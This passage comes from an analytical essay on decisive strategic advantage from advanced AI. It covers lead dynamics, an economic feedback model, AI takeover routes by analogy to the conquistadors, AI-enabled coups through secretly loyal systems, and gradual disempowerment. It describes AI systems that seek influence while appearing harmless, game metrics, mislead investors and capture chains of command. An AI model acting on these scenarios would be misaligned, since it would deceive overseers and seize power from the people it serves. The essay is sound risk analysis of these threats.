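As Kokotajlo had said from the start, the lead needed for victory, measured in years, shrinks as progress speeds up, but the leader's actual lead shrinks in the same proportion. If conquering the world once took a lead of 30 years' worth of ideas, or 3,000 ideas in this example, it still takes 3,000 at any speed, and the leader is only 300 ahead. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth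 century.

Despite the correction, Kokotajlo still thinks that a 30-year lead would have been decisive and that short leads are common. The correction matters less if the leader does much of the world's research itself. He guessed that 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough for a single company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

The length of the initial lead matters least if only the leader speeds up. If the leader in the example learned 1,000 ideas a year while its rival still learned 100, it would be 1,200 ideas ahead after a year, and the rival would need 12 years to learn those ideas. A developer that kept its best research AIs to itself might come close to this for a while. The initial lead therefore matters less than whether rivals get the same tools.

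### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* bases a similar estimate of the lead required on the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition attacked the Iraqi army, which was then the fourth largest in the world and had had plenty of time to prepare its defences. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this difference to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided weapons, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

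He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a lead of two to three years would be equivalent to one of 20 to 30 years, and he thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. If AI improved itself very quickly, a few months might be enough.

The estimate could lead readers to make the same mistake that Kokotajlo found in his own. A country two years ahead has an advantage like the coalition's in the Gulf War only if it has discovered 20 years' worth of technology that its rival lacks and has built the weapons. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and before the ground war began the coalition had spent decades equipping its forces, several months moving them to the region and more than five weeks bombing Iraq.

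The coalition's aim was also limited, since it drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. In a LessWrong post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz makes Weisiger's point about victory and political control, adding Vietnam to the American failures in Afghanistan and Iraq. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where at most a few hundred people live with Stone Age technology and have violently resisted attempts at contact. The example is weak, as Mateusz partly admits, because nobody would gain much from conquering the island.

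The post is more persuasive when it distinguishes winning a war from imposing one's values at an "acceptable moral cost". A democracy that wanted to change another country's government without killing many civilians would need an enormous lead. A dictator could succeed with a smaller one, and an AI that did not care about casualties might need an even smaller one.

### When a lead feeds on itself

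A lead might also grow by itself, because a country with better AI can earn more, buy more computers and improve its AI faster. Sytsma's RAND study models this process for two economies, a leader and a follower. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if this feedback widens the gap faster than the follower can narrow it by imitating and investing.

The model tracks three gaps: in the quality of AI, in how widely each economy uses it, and in computing hardware. A fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, matters when investment responds slowly. When hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has ended, the quality gap *x* and the usage gap *z*, both measured as logarithms, change at these yearly rates:

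change in *x* = λ<sub>x</sub>*x* + β*z*

change in *z* = ρ*x* + λ<sub>z</sub>*z*

The two λs describe what each gap would do by itself. They are negative if the follower tends to catch up, and a λ<sub>x</sub> of −0.14 would halve the quality gap in about five years. A positive λ<sub>x</sub> means that better AI speeds up the making of still better AI. β is how much wider use improves the AI, for instance by supplying data, and ρ is how much better AI encourages wider use. The follower catches up only if

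λ<sub>x</sub> + λ<sub>z</sub> < 0 and λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> > βρ

Suppose both λs are −0.2, so that their product is 0.04. The gaps close if β and ρ are both 0.1, because their product is then only 0.01. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the gaps grow without limit even though the follower copies as quickly as before.

Neither condition depends on the size of the initial lead, so in this model the strength of the feedback determines whether a lead of any size eventually becomes overwhelming or disappears. A shortage of hardware changes the conditions but doesn't guarantee that the follower catches up, because the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware.

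Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). The leader started 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead, with either fast or slow investment. The table shows how many runs ended with the follower catching up and how many produced a hundredfold income gap within 20 years.

| Head start | Investment | Follower catches up | Hundredfold income gap |
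|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 58.4% |

The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs, whatever the head start. A longer head start mainly made the gap more extreme by year 20. In the runs that fit neither column, the lead grew slowly, and the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher after 20 years.

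These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The simulation drew λ<sub>x</sub> from between −0.30 and 0.50, with every value equally likely. About 62 per cent of the runs therefore had self-reinforcing AI progress by assumption, and those runs account for 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without it, more than half ended with the follower catching up, and only 82, or about one in 18, reached a hundredfold gap. In 80 of those 82, the gap grew that large because the leader reinvested in hardware.

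The model also simplifies in ways that favour extreme results. It assumes that AI can do all human work, that AI stays under control, and that the feedback never weakens. In reality, a follower might have more to copy as the gap grew, and Sytsma notes that this could limit the gap to a very large but finite size.

Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage is also not the same as a decisive strategic one. A leader with a hundred times the follower's income could spend a tenth of it on weapons, which would be ten times the follower's entire income. But if the follower had nuclear missiles, the leader would still have to overcome them.

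### Would AI progress compound?

The model's results depend mostly on whether AI progress reinforces itself, and the evidence for the top of Sytsma's range is thin. The study starts from estimates that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster. It then assumes that half of this progress matters for overall AI quality, and that the leader keeps a quarter of its gain in speed after rivals imitate it. This gives a λ<sub>x</sub> of about 0.5. If the leader kept only a tenth, λ<sub>x</sub> would be about 0.2. A steady advantage in speed would also widen the gap by the same amount each year, but the calculation treats it as feedback that widens the gap faster as the gap grows.

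Automated research need not accelerate, because later discoveries may be harder to make. Suppose research becomes twice as fast whenever AI becomes twice as capable, but each doubling of capability takes *k* times as much research as the one before. The time needed for each doubling then changes by a factor of *k*/2. If *k* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes nine and the third less than seven. Even an endless series of doublings would fit into four years, so some other limit, such as a shortage of chips, would have to stop it. If *k* is 3, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows despite the automation. A six-month lead would eventually be worth many doublings if *k* is 1.5, but never more than half a doubling if *k* is 3.

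Researchers disagree about which case is more realistic. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts the philosopher David Thorstad among the sceptics. It also cites diminishing returns to computing power and data, which make advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. But it accepts that improvements in algorithms might not have diminishing returns, and that each new system might then find even better algorithms for the next.

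A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that progress would be uneven because, when a project starts work on a new ability, the easy discoveries come in a burst and then run out. Since projects choose different abilities, one might lead in hacking while another led in robotics. The commenter contrasted a "broad" advantage across many abilities with a "tall" one in a single important ability. If no project had a broad advantage, a decisive advantage would require a tall one that the others could not counter with their own strengths.

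### How rivals catch up

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be decisive even if progress were fast, because improvement may be gradual enough that no single step would let an actor dominate those just behind it. If AI progress consisted of numbered levels, an actor at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who want to win an AI race often seem to imagine a threshold that gives whoever crosses it first this kind of dominance. That idea fits nuclear weapons better, since a country either has them or doesn't.

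Hoarding discoveries is also expensive, because a company that keeps its best AI to itself gives up sales, while competitors that sell theirs can spend the income on research. Kokotajlo thought that wealthy investors or a government would cover the cost, and noted in 2019 that the AI company DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year without running out of support. A leading company can also more easily attract talented staff, and can lobby for rules that hold its rivals back. Whether hoarding is worthwhile depends on the technology. Grace remarks that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret in the hope of taking power, because writing is little use to one person.

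Secrets also leak. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo expects one company to keep secrets better than a whole economy, but a thief can copy a finished AI model as a file, a weakness that cotton mills did not have. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, of which only the highest can stop a determined attack by a major state. In 2025 experts generally put AI companies at level two or three.

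Stealing a model could erase a research lead of several years in a day, but the thief would still need the computers to run it and people able to improve it. A rival can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers, without stealing anything. This works only if the leader lets outsiders use the better model, which gives the leader another reason to keep its best AI to itself.

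A state that can't catch up could try to slow the leader down. Sytsma's study simulated a package of measures, such as chip controls and supply-chain restrictions, that began once the leader's income was five times the follower's. A medium-strength version prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5 per cent of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress but only 6.2 per cent of those with it. Acting earlier helped, though even a strong version prevented only about a quarter of the gaps driven by self-reinforcing progress. These figures apply only if the follower can impose the measures, which is doubtful for a country with a fifth of its rival's income unless it controls something the rival needs.

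The remaining options are sabotage and military attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of both to deter any state from trying to build superintelligence alone, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a missile strike could halt work at a data centre almost at once, but they doubt that the threat would deter states for long. Better algorithms and chips would reduce the need for large data centres, which are the easiest targets. If AI also made the leader's computers secure against hacking, missiles would be rivals' only remaining option, and they might fire them because they were mistaken about what a data centre was doing.

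A leader may also give up part of its lead deliberately. Aschenbrenner suggests that the United States might need to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe. It could do this and stay ahead with a two-year lead, but not with a two-month one. If it didn't pause, it might lose control of the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the very fast progress that could give a state a decisive lead also makes this loss of control more likely. The AI might then gain the advantage instead of the state that won the race.

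### The United States and China

A contest between states would probably be between the United States and China, and Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that an American lead might not last. He expected electricity to limit the biggest data centres more than chips would, and in ten years China had added generating capacity about equal to the United States' total. AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei seemed to offer a third to a half of the performance of Nvidia's for the same price, but he thought China could make up the difference by spending more.

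He expected America's main advantage to come from better algorithms, which might be worth as much as making a data centre 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought security at American companies was so poor that China could steal them. Because one theft can end it, a lead in algorithms is less secure than a lead in chips, which lasts until the rival builds or buys its own.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no real race to build general AI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and developers let anyone download many of the leading models. Those conditions also help rivals keep up without stealing anything. If a race began, governments would probably end those conditions, and leads might then last longer.

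Outsiders may misjudge how long a lead is, because companies don't release their best models immediately. For example, the model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was significantly more capable than any the company had released. Two companies whose public models seem equally capable could therefore be months apart.

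## How much depends on the position from which an AI starts?

Two equally capable AI systems could have very different chances of taking power if one began on a disconnected computer and the other already managed an army's communications. The table compares three starting points for the same system.

| Starting point | What the system would still need | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated, with no money or allies | A way out, computers, money and human helpers | Its operators at first, then computer owners, banks and police |
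| Deployed widely in an economy | Control over armed force, and cooperation between copies that serve different users | Users who withdraw access, the developer, regulators and courts |
| Inside a government, army or AI company | Continued obedience from people and machines, and superiority over other states | Officials and soldiers who refuse, rival agencies and other nuclear powers |

An isolated system would need the largest advantage in ability, because it would have to gain everything it needed while people opposed it, and its operators could end the attempt by unplugging it. A widely deployed system would already have computers and information, but they would be divided among its copies. A copy that handles one firm's invoices, for example, couldn't order another firm's copy to help. A system inside a government would start closest to power, since people would already act on what it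 told them, but they might stop once its instructions seemed suspicious.

A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested that an AI controlling more than half of the world's economic output could probably win by plain military force. That would set an upper limit on what an AI would need, and the dispute is about how far below it an AI could start and still succeed.

### Power that others grant

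Grace argues that what people can do in a modern society depends on whether others employ them, listen to them, pay them or elect them. An AI that gained power by dealing with society would likewise depend on what people let it do. If an AI writes advertisements and its owner collects the fee, the AI gains only as much influence as it can slip into the wording while still producing a good advertisement. Grace also imagines machines that have no rights but are very persuasive. They might convince people that they are an oppressed minority, and people might then willingly give them power.

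People already give AI a good deal of access, for ordinary commercial reasons. By late 2026, users could connect personal agents to their email and payment accounts and let the agents make purchases. AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. Armed forces used AI to help find targets and draft plans, though people were still supposed to make the final decision.

Whoever gave these permissions can take them back. An agent that spends its user's money loses access to it when the user closes the account. But access becomes harder to withdraw when an organisation depends on the AI. A company that has dismissed its bookkeepers can't easily switch off its bookkeeping AI for a month to investigate a suspicion.

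Legal rights would be harder still to withdraw. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a corporate legal form for AI agents and considers the objection that AIs might then control much of the economy. It replies that the income from automation has to go somewhere, that governments could redistribute it to people who lose their jobs, and that people would still vote and regulate AI. This is reassuring only if votes still constrain governments that no longer need the voters' work.

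A state that wants to use AI also has to give it access. For *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, who often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast who can't open their mouth. The paper estimates that America's AI chips could already produce in a single day several times as much text as all the books ever written. Yet by February 2026 this output had not changed the foundations of national power, either because the models were not good enough or because nobody had found the right way to use them.

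*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, offers a framework for explaining how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AI with general human abilities arrives. Slow adoption would hold back an AI with its own aims, because it can't exploit a position in the chain of command until someone gives it one. But a government that fears falling behind has a strong reason to give an AI such a position.

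### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In a 2020 post for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo argued that a small group can start with very little and still take over a large society. His evidence was three European campaigns of the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. According to the usual account, Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlan then drove him out. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Spaniards therefore made up roughly 0.5 to 1.2 per cent of the army that took the city.

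Francisco Pizarro reached the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war. He promised the emperor Atahualpa peace, then ambushed his retinue and gave orders through him for months. After killing him, Pizarro allied with some Inca generals and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital.

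Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, set out to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing its main ports. He too relied on local allies, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons explain all this. He thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and trained them to use it, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. The Portuguese had been taking African ports for a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. The conquistadors succeeded even while fighting among themselves. Kokotajlo infers that an AI could take over even if its technology and cunning were only moderately better, it knew little about the world at first, and it had other AIs as rivals. He stressed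 that he was no historian, but in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading some history books had not changed his overall opinion.

Historians tend to give the Spaniards less credit. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall emphasises disease and the local allies, who fought for their own reasons. In later work he doubts that Cortés held Moctezuma prisoner for as long as he claimed. Cortés had good reason to exaggerate his control, because he was writing to his king to justify an illegal expedition. Camilla Townsend, another historian of the conquest, gives more weight to Spanish technology. If she is right, cunning mattered less than Kokotajlo supposes.

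On disease, Kokotajlo answers that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés did, killed his allies as well as his enemies, and played no part in Afonso's campaigns. But smallpox also killed Moctezuma's successor within months of his taking power, and an epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor whose death led to a civil war. In both empires, disease disrupted the leadership that the invaders were trying to capture. An AI could not count on such luck, though it might attack during a crisis or cause one.

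Afonso achieved less than Kokotajlo says. He failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513, the year by which Kokotajlo says he had completed his plan, and merchants continued to send spices through the Red Sea. He also held ports without ruling the empires behind them. Failures were also more common than Kokotajlo suggests. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived.

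The conquistador cases are better evidence of how hierarchies can be captured than of what cunning can achieve. Pizarro captured the one ruler whom millions of Incas already obeyed, so he did not have to defeat them one by one. The Maya had many small states and no emperor, and the last of those states held out until 1697. An AI might likewise take over a company or a government without fighting it, by gaining control of the people or systems that issue its orders. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them. In his scenario, the advisers become the real rulers and use the people who obey them to put down those who don't.

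This comparison fits an isolated AI less well than one that already has a position. Cortés arrived with soldiers, and his claim to represent a powerful state may, as Kokotajlo grants, have been crucial in getting him an audience. Modern governments are also harder to take over by controlling one person, because laws provide for replacing a leader who is under someone else's control. But a government that routed most of its orders through one AI system would become more like the Inca empire in this respect. A commenter on the post asked why such takeovers are not more common today, and suggested that leading nations might punish them.

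### Handing over decisions

People might also give up control without any attack. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes people handing over decisions because AI makes them well, at least by measures that are easy to check. A police force might judge its AI by the number of reported crimes, which the AI could lower by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while their AI advisers misled them about what their money achieved. Christiano offers this scenario in place of the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

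Christiano thinks training might also produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. At first they would gain it by being useful and looking harmless. Such a system would do best to behave as long as people could recover from a widespread failure of automated systems. Once recovery became impossible, that incentive would disappear, and a war or a cyberattack might start a cascade of failures. People might also lose control quietly, and find out only when automated forces ignored an order from military leaders and the emergency measures turned out to depend on the same systems. They might miss the danger until then because promptly repairing every small failure would prevent the medium-sized ones that serve as warnings.

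*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI sought power. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy but also, less visibly, because these institutions need people. About 60 per cent of American output pays for labour, and states rely on citizens for taxes, administration and military service. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces. A state that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

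Competition would push organisations to put AI in charge. A firm that kept people in charge might lose business to one that did not, and the winner could spend its profits on lobbying against restrictions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values before any AI acts alone.

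Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In one, people might remain rich, through investments or government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the other, which is worse, they could not afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Neither outcome requires anyone to have a decisive strategic advantage. Many AI systems could work for different owners, none able to overpower the others, while people as a whole lost the ability to change course.

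Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a partial test of the argument, since their governments depend less on taxing citizens' work. Many are autocracies, which supports the argument. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may outlast the economic conditions that helped create them. The comparison is limited because every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials.

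In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that such scenarios leave out resistance, because they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. People who see their influence shrinking might organise, and their beliefs about AI could change events before the technology did, much as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank. Jedlička calls a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI a "social singularity". His objection is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. However, Christiano's scenario includes popular movements for reform and states that try to slow down. He expects those states to fall behind their rivals economically and militarily, so resistance would have to succeed in several competing countries at about the same time.

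### Seizing a state from inside

A few people with control of advanced AI could take over a state much faster than this. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who seizes a country today needs many others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would need to persuade fewer people.

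The researchers describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might order that military AI obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Someone at an AI company might secretly train a system to be loyal to them, and every ministry and army unit that used the system would get the hidden loyalty with it. A small group might also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

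Only the last of these requires AI to be much better than humans. AI soldiers no better than human ones could still carry out a coup if they followed orders that human soldiers would refuse. The danger therefore depends more on who commands the systems than on how intelligent they are. The researchers recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders inspect it for secret loyalties, and sharing control of the most capable systems among several institutions. Governments would need to take these steps before their armies depended on AI, because a leader who already commanded loyal machines could ignore the inspectors.

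A successful coup would give its leaders control of only one country. They would still face other nuclear powers, so they would gain a decisive strategic advantage only if their country was already far ahead of its rivals. Their hold on the country might also be insecure, because once they had replaced soldiers and officials with machines, they would have few people to call on if the machines stopped obeying them.

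## Would a decisive advantage be used, and could it be kept?

From the summer of 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. People who discuss AI often cite this as a case of a state declining to use a decisive strategic advantage, but the advantage was decisive only if the bombs would have been enough to win control of the world.

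### The American nuclear monopoly

The stockpile was tiny at first, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

| Year | Bombs | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

In 1947 the average American atomic bomb was about as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one, and that through 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. The first plan for a war with the Soviet Union relied on air bases in Britain, Egypt and India (Gentile, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, 2000). In 1947 a writer in an Air Force journal suggested sending bombers on one-way missions.

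In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), a committee of six officers, two each from the army, navy and air force, assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. They estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity and kill up to 2.7 million people. But the committee expected that it would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and that it would make most of the population more willing to fight. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would later slow them down.

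These estimates assumed that every bomb reached its target, so the real damage would probably have been smaller. The Soviet Union had also just survived a war that killed about 27 million of its people, ten times the committee's highest estimate. But the committee considered only the opening attack. It expected a psychological crisis that the Allies could exploit if they acted quickly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called its psychological conclusions informed opinions on a controversial matter.

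### Who wanted to use the bomb?

A preventive war is one that a country starts because it expects its position to get worse. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, then a supporter of American power, argued that the United States should use its monopoly to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. Winston Churchill, then out of office, held similar views. Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary* reviews a book on the subject by the political scientist George Quester. Quester's list of advocates also includes von Neumann and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project.

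Supporters of preventive war did not necessarily want to conquer the Soviet Union. One option was an ultimatum, under which the Soviet Union would lose one city after another until it accepted international control of its nuclear industry. Russell thought a one-sided nuclear war would be less terrible than a later war in which both sides had the bomb. After 1949 he favoured accommodation. Quester considers this consistent with his earlier view, because the Soviet Union could by then retaliate.

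Historians disagree about how seriously American officials considered preventive war during the nuclear monopoly. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study written for the Pentagon, finds that they did not seriously consider it. Gentile found more interest. In 1947 a board that had evaluated nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll recommended preparing to attack before an enemy could strike. The Joint Chiefs marked the relevant paragraphs for President Truman and agreed that he should consider the change. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, taught that destroying an enemy's forces before they could attack was a form of defence. When he recommended preventive war in a newspaper interview in 1950, the head of the Air Force dismissed him.

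The historian Marc Trachtenberg also thinks the impulse towards preventive war was stronger than most scholars had realised. He changed his mind after studying the records, according to a discussion of his work by Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012) in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, though two of the reviewers think he takes the argument too far. These views are compatible if many officers thought about preventive war but no president came close to ordering one. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

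Truman's administration tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by other means. It bought up known sources of uranium, but the Soviet Union found enough at home and in Czechoslovakia. In 1946 the administration proposed the Baruch Plan, under which the United Nations would control the world's nuclear industry and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. Stalin refused. He had started his own bomb project in 1943 and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. The Office of Net Assessment study points out that the plan would also have left the United States with a hidden advantage, because only Americans had experience of making bombs and they would probably have won the race to make new ones if the agreement had broken down.

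### Was the advantage decisive?

Several practical explanations for why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly are incomplete. The stockpile was small, but the government could have put more money and people into making bombs. The Soviet army was stronger in Europe, but the United States had chosen to bring most of its soldiers home. Many American scientists expected the Soviet bomb to take longer than it did, but even a ten-year monopoly would have ended. For these reasons the Office of Net Assessment study puts most weight on Americans' moral aversion to starting a war. Quester similarly thinks a liberal democracy could not have begun a war of mass destruction in cold blood.

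This explains why the government did not try harder to gain a decisive advantage, but it does not show that the government already had one. The American bombs of 1945 to 1949 could have caused enormous harm, but even the optimistic plan of 1949 would have left the Soviet government in power and its armies in Europe. American intelligence knew little about where the Soviet bomb project was, so an attack might not have met even Pimpale's easier test of stopping a rival from developing stronger technology. The monopoly was therefore a major strategic advantage, which the United States might have made decisive if it had prepared for several years and been willing to kill millions of people.

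The timing supports this judgement. The American arsenal was too small while the monopoly lasted, and by the time it reached 1,169 bombs in 1953, the Soviet Union had bombs too and could at least threaten America's European allies. In 1950 *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's review of American strategy, judged that the United States could probably open the way to victory in a long war with its atomic weapons, but that this force was "not sufficient by itself" to improve the country's position in the Cold War.

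Other dominant powers have held back. In 1807 the British bombarded neutral Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet to keep it from Napoleon. Almost a century later, Admiral John Fisher suggested doing the same to the growing German fleet, and King Edward VII told him he must be mad. Britain built more ships instead. In the early fifteenth century, Ming China sent fleets with up to about 27,000 men across the Indian Ocean, where no other navy could match them. The fleets sometimes used force, but the Chinese government made little attempt to rule the coasts they visited, and it ended the voyages in the 1430s. Expense, threats on China's northern border and rivalry between court factions probably all contributed to that decision.

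The cases of Britain and China show that powerful states often leave opportunities unused. But neither state could have conquered the world with ships alone, and history contains no clear example of a state that could have taken over the world and chose not to.

### Would an AI show the same restraint?

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an AI might be more willing than a human government to use a decisive advantage, partly because it might be less averse to risk. Few states would gamble all their territory on a 10 per cent chance of having ten times as much. An AI that valued every extra unit of resources equally would be indifferent between taking that gamble and keeping what it had.

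A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a planner values its present position at 1, complete defeat at 0 and control of the world at *V*. If *p* is the chance that a takeover would succeed, the planner gains on average by trying when

*p* > 1/*V*

For a prosperous democracy, *V* might be only 1.1, so it would need a 91 per cent chance of success. An AI that valued resources equally and had 1 per cent of the resources it could gain would have a *V* of 100, and a chance of just over 1 per cent would be enough. If the same AI could expect to get half of those resources through trade, *V* would be 2 and it would need a chance above 50 per cent. People could therefore make an attack less attractive by giving an AI something to lose, as well as by making the attack harder. (Any planner might also wait if it expected its chances to improve.)

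Attitudes to risk matter most when an attack might fail. Even a cautious planner could use an advantage so great that success is nearly certain. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest as a warning that an AI might attack with much less than a decisive advantage.

Bostrom also says that many people would refuse on moral grounds to start a war even if they expected good results, whereas an AI might care only about the outcome. He adds that a president depends on generals, officials and soldiers who might refuse or plot against him, and that a single AI would have no such colleagues.

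One objection is that none of this follows from intelligence, since an AI could have modest goals that extra territory would not advance. Today's models also learn from human writing, and their developers train them to follow rules, so they might acquire some human scruples. But language models never chose to accommodate an opponent in Payne's simulated crises, which is a reason not to rely on those scruples. The point about internal divisions is also weaker for a population of AI systems, since copies with different instructions can fight one another.

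A state that commanded AI would still have human leaders with scruples, but AI could weaken the practical limits on them. Truman would have needed aircrews willing to bomb cities, allies willing to lend their air bases and a public willing to support the war. A government with automated forces might need none of these. AI might also offer less bloody options. Truman had to choose between letting a rival arm itself and killing very large numbers of people. A president who could disable a rival's AI laboratories by sabotage, with few deaths, would have much less reason to hold back. American restraint in the 1940s is therefore weak evidence of how a democracy would behave if it could take control easily and with little bloodshed.

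### What would a lasting singleton need?

After winning control of the world, the rulers of a singleton would still have to stop rivals from appearing, keep their own organisation from splitting, preserve their goals and hand power safely to their successors. Failure in any one of these could end their rule.

In 2011 the researcher Samuel Arbesman studied 41 ancient empires and found they lasted about 220 years on average. Old empires were about as likely to collapse in a given year as young ones, which suggests a steady risk of around 0.45 per cent a year. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a government would need to reduce that risk to about 0.00007 per cent a year, about 1/6,500 of the historical rate.

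To make a government last for millions of years, AI would have to prevent almost every kind of collapse. If it eliminated only 90 per cent of the risk, the average empire would last ten times as long, or about 2,200 years.

### How AI could make power last

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by advanced AI, and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years and perhaps much longer. Lock-in means that some feature of the world, such as a set of goals or a distribution of power, becomes nearly impossible to change.

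Their argument starts with information storage. A human institution passes on its goals through people who forget, disagree and die. A computer file can stay exactly the same, because a computer can compare several copies and correct any that differ from the majority. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing in a year, and a computer compares three copies annually, an error survives only when at least two copies have changed in the same place. The chance of that is about three in a trillion per bit each year, so a store of 10<sup>15</sup> bits would still gain about 3,000 errors a year. With 15 copies, at least eight would have to change in the same place, and the expected number of errors falls to about 6 × 10<sup>−30</sup> a year.

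A text can be preserved perfectly and still be reinterpreted. Most of the wording of the American constitution has stayed the same for more than two centuries, but judges have changed their interpretation of it many times. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that an institution could also store minds, either AI systems that understood its founders' wishes or emulations of the founders' brains. Whenever a new question came up, the institution could restart these minds from their original state and ask them. It could also compare newer AI systems with the stored ones and replace any newer system whose goals had drifted.

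Loyal AI systems would carry out the institution's decisions and could act as police, soldiers and officials. The institution could keep copies of these systems at many sites so that no single disaster would destroy them all. If it had no serious rivals, it could take its time and check carefully before changing anything important.

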